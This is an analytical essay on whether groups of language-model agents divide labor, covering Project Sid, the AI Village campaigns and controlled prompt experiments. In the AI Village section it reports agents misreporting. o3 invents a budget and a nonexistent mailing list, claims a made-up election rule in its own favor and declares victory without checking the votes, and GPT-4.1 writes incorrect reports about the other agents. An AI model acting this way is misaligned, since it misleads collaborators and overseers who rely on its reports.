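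The module supplies more than a list of jobs, and it is unclear what the rest contributed to the variety of roles. In a separate test, agents with the module noticed when a character's messages turned from affectionate to annoyed, and agents without it did not. Altera describes the social goals as developing while agents form relationships and opinions of each other, so an agent might choose a different job from its neighbor because of how it regards the neighbor. It's also possible that the content of the summaries hardly matters. They give each agent a different and constantly changing text to read, which could be enough to lead identical models to choose different roles.

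A simple control would give each agent summaries from a different run of the village. The amount and variety of text would stay about the same, but the agents could not use it to work out which jobs were vacant. If the agents still took on different roles, they were not responding to each other's work.

A later experiment shows why such a control matters. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, ran groups of eight copies of one Qwen model that differed only in a private briefing. The copies discussed a public budget in pairs for 30 rounds and filled in a short personality questionnaire before and after. Their answers moved about 0.9 points further, summed over five personality factors, than those of copies that had the same briefings but no discussion. In a third condition, each copy wrote private reflections for 30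 rounds instead. These copies' answers moved about 0.7 points further than those of copies that did neither, so writing alone reproduced roughly three quarters of the effect. The difference between discussion and private reflection was too small to distinguish from chance.

The same proportion may not hold in a Minecraft village, because answering a personality questionnaire is very different from choosing between farming and mining. But the ablation in *Project Sid* simply compares interaction with no interaction, and with the questionnaire, that comparison would have led us to attribute the whole shift to the other agents.

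### Ninety agents, three observations

Each condition had 90 agents across its three runs. Zheng and colleagues argue that a group of interacting agents should count as a single observation, because every agent's behavior depends on the others'. By that standard, Altera had three observations per condition rather than 90.

Even if all three villages with social awareness had higher role entropy than all three without it, an exact two-sided permutation test would give a p-value of 0.10, because six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways and two of those splits would be that extreme. Zheng and colleagues had the same limit in one of their comparisons and called that result exploratory. Altera shows 95 percent confidence intervals across the three simulations but doesn't explain how it calculated them. With three runs, the standard interval extends 4.3 standard errors on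 each side of the average, compared with about 2 for a large sample.

Three runs can still be convincing if the difference is large enough, and Altera's statement that the ablated agents "failed to specialize" suggests a large difference. Three runs are much less useful for finer questions, such as whether the same named agent became a guard each time, which Altera doesn't report.

### Taxpayers, priests and a thousand agents

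*Project Sid* includes several other experiments, and in most of them the agents had different traits or occupations from the start.

| Experiment | Agents | Length | What the agents were given | What the researchers studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialization | 30 | 20 minutes | The same traits and goal | Roles |
| Taxation | 29 | 20 minutes | Different occupations and traits | Tax payments and voting |
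| Relationships | 50 | Over 4 hours | Different personalities | Who liked whom |
| Culture | 500 | 2.5 hours | Random traits, with 20 assigned priests | Memes and religion |
| Largest runs | Over 1,000 | Not reported | Not reported | Nothing, because the server couldn't keep up |

In the taxation experiment, 25 agents paid taxes and voted on changes to the tax law, while three more campaigned for higher or lower taxes and one managed the election. The first trait of one taxpayer, Builder_Axel, was "You are a builder." According to its other traits, it could get materials from miners and buy them from the merchant. Any division of labor in this village therefore began in the configuration files. Altera mentions a guard that chose to watch over the community chests in several runs, but an agent already assigned the job of guard only has to choose what to guard.

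The 500-agent run tracked how ideas spread between six towns and the surrounding countryside. A language model generated the agents' traits. One agent, Nona, was "laid-back and known for avoiding work or responsibility". The 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, had traits that drove them to convert others, so no agent had to discover the role of priest. The number of converts grew throughout the run.

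The agents that *Project Sid* showed taking on jobs without assigned occupations lived in villages of 30 for 20 minutes. Altera also ran simulations with 1,000 agents, but it didn't analyze them in the paper because the overloaded server made agents sporadically unresponsive. Press coverage has blurred these distinctions. BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village* describes a thousand agents that divided their labor among farming, building and trading, with some becoming leaders and others priests, and a picture caption says the agents ran for days. The Transmitter's *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* similarly describes 1,000 agents set free in Minecraft.

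The press accounts may still describe things that Altera's staff saw in unpublished runs. But Robert Yang, who led the project, told BBC Science Focus that groups got stuck in endless polite agreement or chased impossible goals, and that the team "needed to introduce things into the society" to stop it from collapsing. The article doesn't specify what the team added. Altera also mentions a scenario in which a queen delegated tasks to managers, who passed them on to workers. That kind of hierarchy differs from 30 equals sorting themselves into farmers and miners.

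### Criticism and later work

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) make the most direct published criticism of *Project Sid* in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, a review of 35 social simulations built on language models. They fault *Project Sid* and an earlier study for "merely observing the simulated system and claiming that it matches human behavior". This is a fair criticism of the comparison with human civilization, because Altera didn't compare its villagers with data on how people divide work. It is less fair to the specialization experiment, which included an ablation and repeated runs, while most of the studies in the review relied on a single run.

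In the journal version of the review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg write that Altera checked whether agents took on roles that matched their "predefined traits". That can't be right for the specialization experiment, because all its agents had the same traits. Under their more useful standard for good validation, a study should test the mechanism it is meant to explain, compare the results with human data or preregistered benchmarks, and report multiple runs, with checks on important settings where feasible. Altera reported multiple runs, but none that varied the lines of the goal prompt one at a time, and those are the settings that most need checking in this experiment.

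*A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (2024) reads more into the ablation than it shows. It says *Project Sid* demonstrates that agents who see many peers doing one task are more likely to choose another, and that memory and repetition then reinforce their roles. This is plausible, but Altera didn't measure it. Testing it would require recording how many others were farming each time an agent chose a goal, then checking whether a higher number made the agent less likely to farm. The goal logs might contain enough information for that analysis. The effect of memory is also hard to isolate because the prompt repeats the agent's last goal with a request to keep it.

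*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) cites *Project Sid* for "spontaneous role specialization" and lists its duration as four hours, but that was the length of some of Project Sid's other runs, not the ones on role specialization. The simulation in *Emergence World* ran for 15 days, but its system prompt gave each agent a role, such as scientist, engineer or conflict mediator, so it doesn't test whether agents would have found such roles themselves.

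Neither Altera nor anyone else appears to have published a rerun of the 30-agent village. Altera now calls itself Fundamental Research Labs and has moved into office software such as Shortcut, an agent that works in Excel. Yang told BBC Science Focus that members of the public who tried the Minecraft agents found them too independent, with agents saying they wanted to do their own thing and then running away.

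The closest later parallel is Google DeepMind's *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), in which four copies of one agent started in a new Minecraft world with the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents controlled their characters by writing short programs, and they won after 27 hours and 14 minutes. Nobody gave them roles or personality traits, but the prompt included the line "the players decide how to share the work", which at least suggests dividing the work.

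These agents divided the work over chat. Ten minutes into the run, one agent proposed a plan, another replied within a minute with a different one, and a third answered "Copy that!" Soon one agent was scouting for food and supplies, one was mining diamonds, one was smelting iron and making tools, and one was preparing a portal to the next part of the game. An explicit agreement like this is easier to trace than the roles in *Project Sid*, because the proposal and the reply are in the chat log.

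The agents also did work outside their job titles. The toolmaker later found a fortress and worked out the location of the dragon's portal, and the agent that had gathered food destroyed six of the ten crystals that kept healing the dragon. The agents changed jobs as the team's needs changed over 27 hours. Faldor and colleagues describe a single run, with no comparison team that lacked the chat or the line about sharing work. They have a record of every program the agents ran, which would be enough to measure how far each agent specialized.

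## Who did what in the AI Village campaigns?

The agents in the AI Village run on different companies' models and work on the real internet, unlike the 30 villagers in *Project Sid*, who had the same traits and lived in a game. AI Digest, a charity that publishes demonstrations of current AI, started the village in April 2025 with four agents and gave them the goal of choosing a charity together and raising as much money for it as possible. AI Digest's descriptions of the set-up don't mention assigned jobs, but one agent came to run the Twitter account, another became the team's Reddit ambassador, and a later arrival made the team's images.

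Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access and a Google account, and they all share a group chat. Adam Binksmith, AI Digest's founder, explains in *How the AI Village works* that each agent's prompt includes the latest chat messages and a set of notes, which the agent writes itself and shortens when they grow too long.

In *The AI Village*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Binksmith said that staff sent the goal once, as a chat message, and that the prompt didn't repeat it. Every few seconds, agents in *Project Sid* read an instruction to keep their current subgoal. Binksmith mentions no such instruction in the village, so an agent that kept the same job for weeks probably had to rely on its notes, its online accounts or the chat.

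Most accounts of who did what come from AI Digest. Its staff wrote recaps of the campaigns, and Claude models wrote profiles of the agents and summaries of each goal. AI Digest warns that the Claude-written texts might contain inaccuracies, and some do. In AI Digest's *GPT-4o*, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes that agent as carrying on "through Day 190", although the same page lists it as leaving after 12 days. The staff recaps also depend partly on machine summaries. Shoshannah Tekofsky explains in *Season 1 Recap* that the team had 60 hours of footage summarized automatically and then looked for patterns in the summaries.

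### The 2025 charity campaign

The first team consisted of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. Binksmith reports in *Introducing the AI Village* that the agents began by researching charities and that o1 made a spreadsheet comparing them. They chose Helen Keller International and also raised money for Malaria Consortium.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the work that donors could see. According to Tekofsky, it set up the first donation page on JustGiving, created a Twitter account and posted on it regularly, hosted a question-and-answer session, sent out a press release and wrote a post for the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Staff considered it clearly the best performer. Because it took on such varied tasks, it was closer to a generalist than a specialist.

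Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted much the same things as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with less success. It failed to set up a JustGiving campaign while 3.7 succeeded in setting one up. The two closely related models duplicated the work instead of dividing it.

The clearest division of labor was an agreement to split the social media platforms. o1 got Reddit, where it tried to collect "karma", the approval points that a new account often needs before it can post in popular forums. Reddit suspended the account for being a bot before o1 could carry out the rest of the plan. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept a working social media campaign going, so the planned split did not become a lasting pattern of work.

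o1 also did much more than Reddit. In the machine-written profile AI Digest's *o1*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes it researching charities and then spending six days failing to send one press release with an attachment. The list of o1's last computer sessions on the same page supports part of this. On April 14 and 15, o1 worked on the press release email, looked for local media outlets and fixed a file-sharing problem for another agent. None of the five listed sessions was about Reddit, although Reddit may already have suspended the account by then.

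According to staff, GPT-4o contributed least. It kept pausing itself for reasons they never worked out, and Tekofsky calls it the team's slacker. But AI Digest's activity counts show that it was busy while active. It ran 143 computer sessions and took 1,966 actions in 18 active hours, while o1 ran 141 sessions and took 2,251 actions in 30 active hours over nearly the same period. Still, GPT-4o was not very effective. According to its machine-written profile, it checked donation totals, spent hours sharing a document and repeatedly opened a drawing program when trying to read email.

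AI Digest then replaced three of the four agents with newer models. According to its timeline, GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o on April 15, o3 replaced o1 on April 16, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet on April 24. GPT-4.1 wrote incorrect reports about what the others were doing, took on tasks and dropped them, and produced documents that nobody used. Staff eventually prompted it to go to sleep. o3 concentrated on making images for the fundraiser with Canva and ChatGPT. Every agent had had trouble sending files to the others, and Gemini solved this by sharing a social media banner through the file-sharing service LimeWire.

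The agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for Malaria Consortium. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with most of that money. But she later identified people watching the village as the main source of donations, and they may have been responding to the whole group, so it's hard to credit one agent. o1 recorded a total of $400 in its final notes, so about four fifths of the money arrived after the first replacements, but this doesn't show that the new agents' work brought it in.

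The campaign lasted 30 days according to Tekofsky's recap and 38 according to the machine-written entry in AI Digest's timeline. The timeline probably counts calendar days, while the recap counts only the days the village ran, which were normally weekdays. The 38 days from April 2 include 28 weekdays, close to the recap's figure.

### Did o3 inherit o1's habit?

Tekofsky writes that o3 "continued the tradition that o1 set" by specializing mostly in one task that supported the team. One possible explanation is that both are OpenAI reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and such models might tend to pick one task and stay with it.

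o3 may instead have taken over o1's position in the team. By mid-April, Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had the donation page and the Twitter account, which would have left a newcomer only supporting work. o3 probably didn't inherit o1's notes. A month later, when another newcomer made things up on its first day, Binksmith told it that it didn't need to know everything because it had only just joined. But o3 could see from the recent chat what the others were doing.

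The other replacements give each reading some support. GPT-4.1 joined the same team a day before o3, when the main jobs were just as firmly taken, but it never settled into one supporting task, which suggests that an open position isn't enough to make an agent specialize. Gemini 2.5 Pro came from a different company and took on supporting work, which suggests that an agent doesn't need OpenAI's training to do so.

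It's also doubtful that each agent kept to a single task. In AI Digest's profile *o3*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes o3 as the group's "infrastructure custodian" from the very start, setting up the donation tracker and online forms, and doesn't mention images. The profile covers nearly eight months, so Claude may have mistakenly attributed o3's later work to its first weeks. But if o3 did set up the tracker as well as making images, and o1 handled spreadsheets and press releases as well as Reddit, both had several jobs.

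### A story for 100 people

In May 2025, AI Digest let the agents choose their next goal. According to AI Digest's own *Season 2 Recap*, the agents wanted to write an interactive story. Staff hinted that this was a little unambitious, and the agents combined it with a suggestion from Twitter, planning to write the story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

Within hours, four agents had taken on different tasks. GPT-4.1, which had been very unhelpful during the fundraiser, wrote the whole story in the chat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned it into slides, Gemini 2.5 Pro made art for it, and o3 started looking for a venue. A week later AI Digest replaced GPT-4.1 with o4-mini, and the next day it replaced o4-mini with Claude Opus 4.

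Several of these jobs produced little. Gemini never managed to share most of its art, and staff recovered it from Gemini's computer after the event. o3, which was in charge of the venue, invented a budget for it. Over 26 days, o3 sent one recorded email to a venue, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent three and Claude Opus 4 sent four. o3 also mentioned a 93-name mailing list that had never existed, and all four agents spent four days looking for it.

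Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled most of the contact with guests. It made the sign-up form, fixed it when a viewer reported that it didn't work, and promoted the event on Twitter. Claude Opus 4 emailed two people from the sign-up list about hosting, and both agreed. But Larissa Schiavo had already volunteered in reply to a tweet from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only agent that emailed her. o3 insisted that it could phone her, or go to the park and read the story itself.

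o3 had also acquired a title. In the podcast interview, Binksmith recounts that it named itself "ops lead", probably while the agents were discussing their roles, and from then on was keen to tell the others what to do. After viewers suggested an election, Claude Opus 4 voted for a new leader and Claude 3.7 Sonnet voted to keep o3. Gemini had technical problems and didn't vote in time. o3 declared that under the stated rules a missing vote counted in its favor, but there were no such rules. The agents then surveyed people who had attended the event. o3 announced that it had won without looking at the responses, and when Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked them, the preferred option was rotating leadership.

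Humans did a good deal of the work. Staff told the agents to give up on venues and pick a park, and o3 then quickly chose Dolores Park in San Francisco. Staff also supplied someone to stream the event and told the agents to find a host. A viewer pointed out that the agents could book a library room online instead of by phone. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, viewers also had to teach the agents to paste links instead of retyping them. Schiavo brought a laptop and a satellite internet connection, read the story aloud, counted the audience's votes and told the agents when one branch of the plot made no sense.

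According to the staff recap, 23 people attended the event on June 18. Schiavo gives the number as "20-odd" in one place and about 25 in another, and the figure in the machine-written summary is also about 25. Many were people Schiavo knew or others interested in AI safety.

### The 2026 charity campaign

For the village's first anniversary, AI Digest had newer models raise money again, this time for Doctors Without Borders. They raised $510. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the lower total mainly to a loss of human interest. Viewers could no longer write in the chat, and agents had become less of a novelty.

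By then the village had many more agents, and AI Digest usually divided them between two rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and one for the rest. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, a summary written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, describes the first room as running the campaign and the second as mostly busy with a role-playing game. The same model was also one of the fundraisers, which is a reason for some caution about its account of who did what.

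Tekofsky describes what each model did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote eccentric marketing strategies and posted on a message board for AI agents. Claude Opus made the donation page and a promotional video, and produced an enormous amount of text, including 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on one small blogging platform for agents. GPT-5.4 ran a Twitter account that gained barely ten followers, and repeatedly searched the village's history to monitor the other agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to post on the discussion sites Hacker News and LessWrong. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 joined in the last days and achieved nothing notable.

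The agents' work overlapped a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) both posted about the fundraiser on the EA Forum. Most of the agents' promotion addressed other AI agents, which don't donate. Christine Kozobarich, who followed the village as an outside observer, found in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents put more effort into proving that donations were safe than into reaching potential donors.

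AI Digest's rules may have pushed the agents toward the same job. The agents had to ask permission before contacting people who hadn't approached them, but they could contact outside AI agents freely. Another explanation, from Tekofsky, is that they had just spent a week talking to agents outside the village and kept doing so. Either way, several agents could end up posting on the same kind of site without choosing it as a specialty.

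Closing the chat also didn't remove human influence. According to the machine-written summary, a supporter with the username Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could create a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible, and suggested that the team build a game. The agents did both. They also believed that the 2025 campaign had raised only $232, which was the sum on one of its pages, until Binksmith corrected them. Tekofsky urged them to do more than post links.

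### A second event and a missing agent

The main account of the village's second public event, in June 2026, was also written by a model. According to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026), more than 70 people signed up and 15 came. AI Digest had assigned Schiavo to help, and she signed the rental agreement and did the shopping, so the agents never faced the venue problem that o3 had failed to solve.

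GPT-5.5 wrote most of the planning documents described in the summary, covering the schedule, food and print materials. Claude Opus 4.8 caught a wrong address before it reached every flyer and wrote checklists for the human helpers. Claude Fable 5 arrived on the second day, tested the materials from a shy guest's point of view, and built a game and a wall display for guests' contributions. Kimi K2.6 missed its cues twice on the night of the event.

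Hours before the event, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, which had built two of the main attractions, because of a US government export control directive. Gemini 3.5 Flash took over clearing test entries from the display, and Claude Opus 4.8 took responsibility for bugs. When Gemini 3.5 Flash was paused with two spam entries remaining, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was working in the other room, hid them. The remaining agents could evidently do parts of Fable 5's job, but they still duplicated work. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a one-page guide for helpers, and Gemini 3.5 Flash immediately announced the same file. Similar overlaps happened several times that day.

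### The replacements as a natural experiment

AI Digest didn't swap models to study roles, but each swap changed one member of a working team, and the 2026 fundraiser repeated the 2025 goal with newer versions of some of the same models. If a role belongs to a model, it should follow that model from one campaign to the next. By the staff's accounts, the main jobs went to these agents:

| Job | Charity, 2025 | Story event, 2025 | Charity, 2026 |
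|---|---|---|---|
| Donation or sign-up page | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus |
| Twitter | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5.4 |
| Images or video | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus |

The most informative comparison is between the two 2025 campaigns, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took part in both and kept their notes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept the same jobs, but o3 went from making images to looking for a venue. Gemini took over the images, although o3 made one poster, which was solid yellow. So o3 changed jobs when the goal changed, even though it was the same model with the same accumulated notes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have kept its jobs because it already had a Twitter account with followers.

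Replacements within a campaign also make it hard to tie a role to a company or a place in the team. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 came from the same company and held the same place, but GPT-4o kept falling asleep, while GPT-4.1 was so active that staff asked it to stop. During the charity campaign, GPT-4.1 sent 37.8 chat messages per hour and GPT-4o sent 12.8.

During the story event, three models successively filled one place on the team over two days. GPT-4.1 had written the story. o4-mini asked everyone for status updates, like "a new middle manager", according to AI Digest's *o4-mini*, another machine-written profile. Claude Opus 4 then worked on venues and guests. By the time o4-mini arrived, the story existed and the team needed a venue, so the differences in the models' work may reflect the stage of the project rather than different specialties.

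A Claude model built a donation page in both 2025 and 2026. This is only weak evidence of a tendency shared by Claude models, since two of the four original agents in 2025 were Claudes, as were two of the four main fundraisers Tekofsky describes in 2026. If the job had gone to one of the four at random each year, a Claude would have gotten it both times with probability 1/4. The Twitter job went to a Claude in 2025 and a GPT model in 2026.

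Tekofsky argues that model families have distinctive patterns of behavior, but her examples are mostly about how the models worked and how well they did, rather than which roles they took. She cites o1's Reddit suspension and GPT-5.4's failure on Twitter as evidence that GPT models don't do well on social media. OpenAI's models still took on social media work in both years, and did it badly.

### What the campaigns can't separate

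AI Digest runs one copy of each model, with one set of notes, so it's impossible to tell whether a behavior comes from the model or from that copy's history, as Tekofsky acknowledges. Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded repeated interface errors in its notes and came to expect more of them, and a fresh copy might not have done so. Binksmith did once add a second Claude Opus 4.5, running in a different harness, and noticed no major difference in competence over four months, but he doesn't compare the jobs the two copies took on.

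A replacement agent started later than the agent it replaced, when different work was left to do and other agents were already established. If o3 had started on April 2, it might have taken the Twitter account.

AI Digest built the computer controls on Anthropic's demonstration software, and Binksmith found that Claude models were good at clicking in the right place. Other models needed an extra tool to find a button's coordinates, and Gemini agents later received written reminders to use it. An agent that could click reliably was more likely to finish setting up a donation page, whatever work it was inclined to do. A division of work on this basis would be comparative advantage, in which each agent does what it is relatively best at, but the advantage would come partly from the controls.

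In 2025, anyone watching could write in the chat. Visitors offered useful advice, but they also got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make video games and Gemini to tutor mathematics in Spanish, so an agent's choice of task may have come from a viewer.

The organizers told agents to stop writing documents, stop looking for venues and, in GPT-4.1's case, stop working. They also decided which agents left. A struggling agent was more likely to be removed than to find work that suited it better.

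Repeating a campaign with the same models and fresh notes would help with most of these problems. AI Digest has done something similar with a contest to complete as many online games as possible in a week. When agents had the group chat, they announced which games they were beating and others copied them. In reruns without shared information, each agent stayed with the first game it found. This is almost the opposite of *Project Sid*, where agents that knew about each other took on more varied roles. The contest agents were competing, so it made sense to copy a successful rival, whereas agents with a shared goal have a reason to take on different roles.

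AI Digest has also given some of the village's goals to a single agent. Tekofsky reports that one agent was typically about as effective as the whole village. Any division of labor the agents achieved usually didn't make up for their duplicated work and shared mistakes.

Researchers can now examine the roles more directly because AI Digest gave them access to over a year of the agents' records in June 2026. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* contains thousands of hours of activity. Sorting o3's computer sessions from April and May 2025 by task would show whether it mainly made images, as Tekofsky describes, or mainly kept the donation tracker.

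## Do roles come from the prompt or from the interaction?

In the AI Village, the agents differed in base model, notes, tools and starting date, so we can't tell from the record which of these led an agent to its job. Experiments can change one factor at a time. One study varied the models and the prompt in a group chat, and another deleted a team's role descriptions.

### Seven models in a group chat

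El Kandoussi studied group chats in which seven different models planned a fictional project, usually a food-delivery app. The prompt gave each agent only its own nickname, such as Agent-B, and those of the others. El Kandoussi also included an eighth model, DeepSeek R1, to see how the others would react when it failed. Its host had retired it, so the chat showed an error notice on each of its turns. The study had 12 series, most of which changed one feature of this set-up, for a total of 208 runs and 13,786 messages.

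The profile of each agent records how often its messages showed each of five traits, and the definitions are strict. An agent leads when it assigns a task to another agent by name, and it agrees when it names an agent and expresses agreement. Greetings and other small talk are messages of fewer than 15 words without substance, such as "Got it." Comments on the conversation itself are a fourth trait. Technical detail means naming at least two technologies. The groups differed in how similar their members' profiles were:

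| Group | What the prompt contained | Runs | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven different models | Nickname and list of others | 21 | 0.56 |
| Eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B | Nickname and list of others | 21 | 0.85 |
| Seven different models | Real model names instead of nicknames | 21 | 0.77 |
| Seven different models | Nickname only | 15 | 0.56 |
| Seven different models | List of others only | 15 | 0.68 |
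| Seven different models | Nothing | 15 | 0.89 |

The mixed groups were clearly less uniform than the groups of copies. El Kandoussi concludes that agents differentiate when they have both different base models and at least some social context in the prompt.

Showing the agents real model names, such as "GPT-OSS 120B", raised the similarity by 0.21, or 72 percent of the difference between a mixed group and a group of copies, even though the models were the same in both conditions. A few words in the prompt that assign no roles can apparently change a group's diversity almost as much as replacing its models.

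Some of this may be due to the measure, which can make a group look more uniform when its agents show less social behavior. With real names, all the agents wrote more technical messages and did less leading and agreeing. Suppose one agent leads in 30 percent of its messages and gives technical detail in 40 percent, while another agrees in 30 percent and gives technical detail in 40 percent. Their cosine similarity is 0.64. If both stop leading and agreeing, it rises to 1, even if one now gives technical detail six times as often as the other, because cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the numbers.

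The same may be true of the empty prompt. An agent that doesn't know the others' names can hardly assign a task to one of them by name. This would also explain why removing only the nickname or only the list had no detectable effect, since either line tells an agent that it is in a group with named members. But the result for removing the nickname is inconclusive. Similarity rose from 0.56 to 0.68, and the reported effect size corresponds to a p-value of about 0.13 before correction for multiple tests. Fifteen runs could easily be too few to detect a moderate effect.

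### How the groups responded to the crashed agent

After filtering out false positives, El Kandoussi counted 166 messages that responded to DeepSeek's failure. Only 13 of them came from the basic set-up, where they appeared in 6 of the 21 runs and made up a little under 1 percent of messages. In eight of the 13, an agent just noted that DeepSeek was missing. In two, an agent took over its work, and in three, an agent gave its tasks to others.

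El Kandoussi presents this as a group compensating for a lost member. The analogy to a village replacing its only guard is weak, because DeepSeek failed from its first turn and never did any work that the others needed to replace. Some of the responses are also hard to read as compensation. One agent treated the error notice as news about the project, thanking another for the "heads up" about the retired model and promising to look at the recommended alternatives.

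The groups of Llama copies produced no such messages, but they contained no crashed agent. Agents working alone produced none either.

### Does the absence of a behavior in isolation show that the group created it?

El Kandoussi's main argument for interaction is that the coded traits almost disappeared when each model worked alone. Leading, agreeing, small talk and comments on the conversation all fell to zero. But an isolated agent has nobody to lead or agree with, and a model's habits may show only around other agents. The strict definitions make the result even less informative, since an agent must name another agent to count as leading or agreeing.

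El Kandoussi pooled each agent's behavior over the 21 runs of the basic series and found significant differences between agents on all five traits. If the groups had worked out afresh in each run who would lead and who would agree, most of these differences would have averaged out. Each agent therefore seems to have had habits that recurred from run to run. The most likely source is its base model, although its nickname or place in the speaking order could also have contributed.

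The groups of copies are the better test of whether interaction can differentiate identical agents, and they remained fairly uniform. Their similarity of 0.85 leaves some room for differences, but each agent sent only about 11 messages per run, few enough for profiles to differ by chance. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model used as a baseline, and it may be unusually consistent. Copies of Kimi K2, which wrote more small talk than most, might have been less similar. The Llama groups also had eight working agents and no error notices, while the mixed groups had seven working agents and regularly received error notices they could discuss. Running seven sets of copies, one for each model and each with a crashed member, would remove these doubts.

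Even then, the results would concern talk and not enacted roles, because there was no app to build.

### What happens when the role descriptions disappear?

In *Beyond Division of Labor*, three copies of one model took turns working on a competition mathematics problem in assigned roles. The Planner broke the problem into steps, the Executor carried them out, and the Reviewer checked the result and decided whether to submit it. The researchers then gave all three agents the same instruction: "You are one of three agents collaboratively solving this problem. Continue the work." They kept the turn order, shared message history, number of model calls and evaluator the same. They tested each of three base models on up to 1,600 problems.

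The team's division of labor depended mostly on one instruction, which forbade the Planner to calculate or state an answer. Without the role descriptions, the share of first cycles (one turn for each agent) in which all three agents gave their own final answer rose from at most 12.0 percent to at least 84.6 percent. Most of this change came from the Planner, which answered in at most 18.3 percent of first cycles with its role description and at least 88.9 percent without it. The Executor, whose job was to answer, did so in nearly all cases either way.

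Part of the increase reflects the new prompt's request for an answer from every agent, and the researchers didn't test a prompt that removed only the Planner's prohibition. However, for two of the models, the numbers in the Planner's and Executor's messages overlapped much more without roles, so the Executor was redoing the Planner's calculations as well as repeating its answer.

The agents had enough information to settle who would do what. They spoke in a fixed order, later agents could read what earlier ones had written, and each prompt gave the agent's number in the sequence. The first agent could have planned and left the calculation to the second, but it usually solved the whole problem. This suggests that a difference between agents isn't enough to make them divide the work, and that they also need a reason to.

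These problems gave the agents little reason to specialize. A team's first answer was correct equally often with and without assigned roles for gemma-4, about equally often for Llama 3.3, and 5 percentage points more often without roles for gpt-oss. Since the same model played every part, calling one copy a planner gave it no ability that the others lacked. Roles did hurt teams after a wrong first answer, because the Reviewer often withheld the next attempt and the team then got no feedback. When the researchers kept gemma-4's role prompts but submitted an answer in every cycle, the share of wrong first answers that the team eventually corrected rose from 19.8 to 61.3 percent.

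Each team had at most six cycles per problem and started afresh on the next one, so the agents had no time to develop habits. The experiment shows that an assigned division of labor can disappear when the instructions for it are removed, but it didn't test whether the same agents would develop one over a week of varied work.

Prompts that produce the result under study are common in this field. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audited 576 simulated societies of language-model agents. Among studies of collaboration and division of labor that reported enough to judge, only 27.8 percent avoided prompts that steered agents toward the outcome, compared with 46.7 percent of all studies. The category is small, and 27.8 percent would correspond to 5 of 18 studies. The auditors also reran five experiments under stricter conditions and found that the reported effects often vanished or reversed, but the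 examples they describe, such as messages decaying in a game of telephone, aren't about division of labor.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better experiment would give a group one goal, a fixed list of tasks that each agent could also do alone, and no instructions about dividing them. It would then cross three factors:

- Persona: either none, or a different one for each agent that mentions no occupation.
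- Base model: either the same for all agents, with separate groups for each model, or a mixture.
- Contact: working alone, working alone with extra private writing, reading a recording of another group, or working with live partners.

This makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 kinds of group. Personas, models, names and places in the turn order should rotate, so that each persona runs on each model, under each name and in each place equally often. Otherwise it would be unclear whether an agent farms because of its persona, its model or the fact that it always moves first.

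Repeating each kind of group makes it possible to split the measured division of labor into two parts. Let $A$ be the agent, $T$ the task and $R$ the run. If every agent does the same share of the work in every run, then

$$I(A;T \mid R) = I(A;T) + I(A;R \mid T)$$

The left side is the mutual information between agent and task within a run, averaged over runs. $I(A;T)$ is the mutual information after pooling all the runs, so it measures roles that recur. The remainder, $I(A;R \mid T)$, measures roles that move between agents from run to run. Suppose four agents divide four jobs perfectly in every run, which gives 2 bits on the left. If every agent keeps the same job across runs, all 2 bits are in $I(A;T)$. If the assignment is random in each run, $I(A;T)$ approaches 0 as the number of runs grows, although after ten runs it would still average a little over 0.2 bits by chance.

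Because the features rotate, researchers can replace $A$ with the persona, the model, the name or the turn position and see which of them predicts the task. Roles that move between agents need a different test, since they don't necessarily come from interaction. Four agents working alone could each pick a job at random and then keep it because their notes mention it. They would still average 1.32 bits. Agents with live partners show that they respond to each other only if they average more than that.

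The recording serves a similar purpose. An agent reads what the members of another group said and did, but they can't respond to it. If researchers show one recording to many copies of an agent, differences between the copies measure sampling noise, because they all start with the same input. Researchers can also edit the recording so that nobody farms. If most copies then start farming, they are responding to the vacancy. With live partners, several agents may see the same vacancy and all rush to fill it, so the group also needs a way for some of them to back down, which a recording can't test.

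The results would mean different things:

| Comparison | Possible result | What it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone and in a group | It favors the same job in both | The prompt or the base model gives it the role |
| Private writing and live partners | Equally strong division of labor | Chance and memory are enough |
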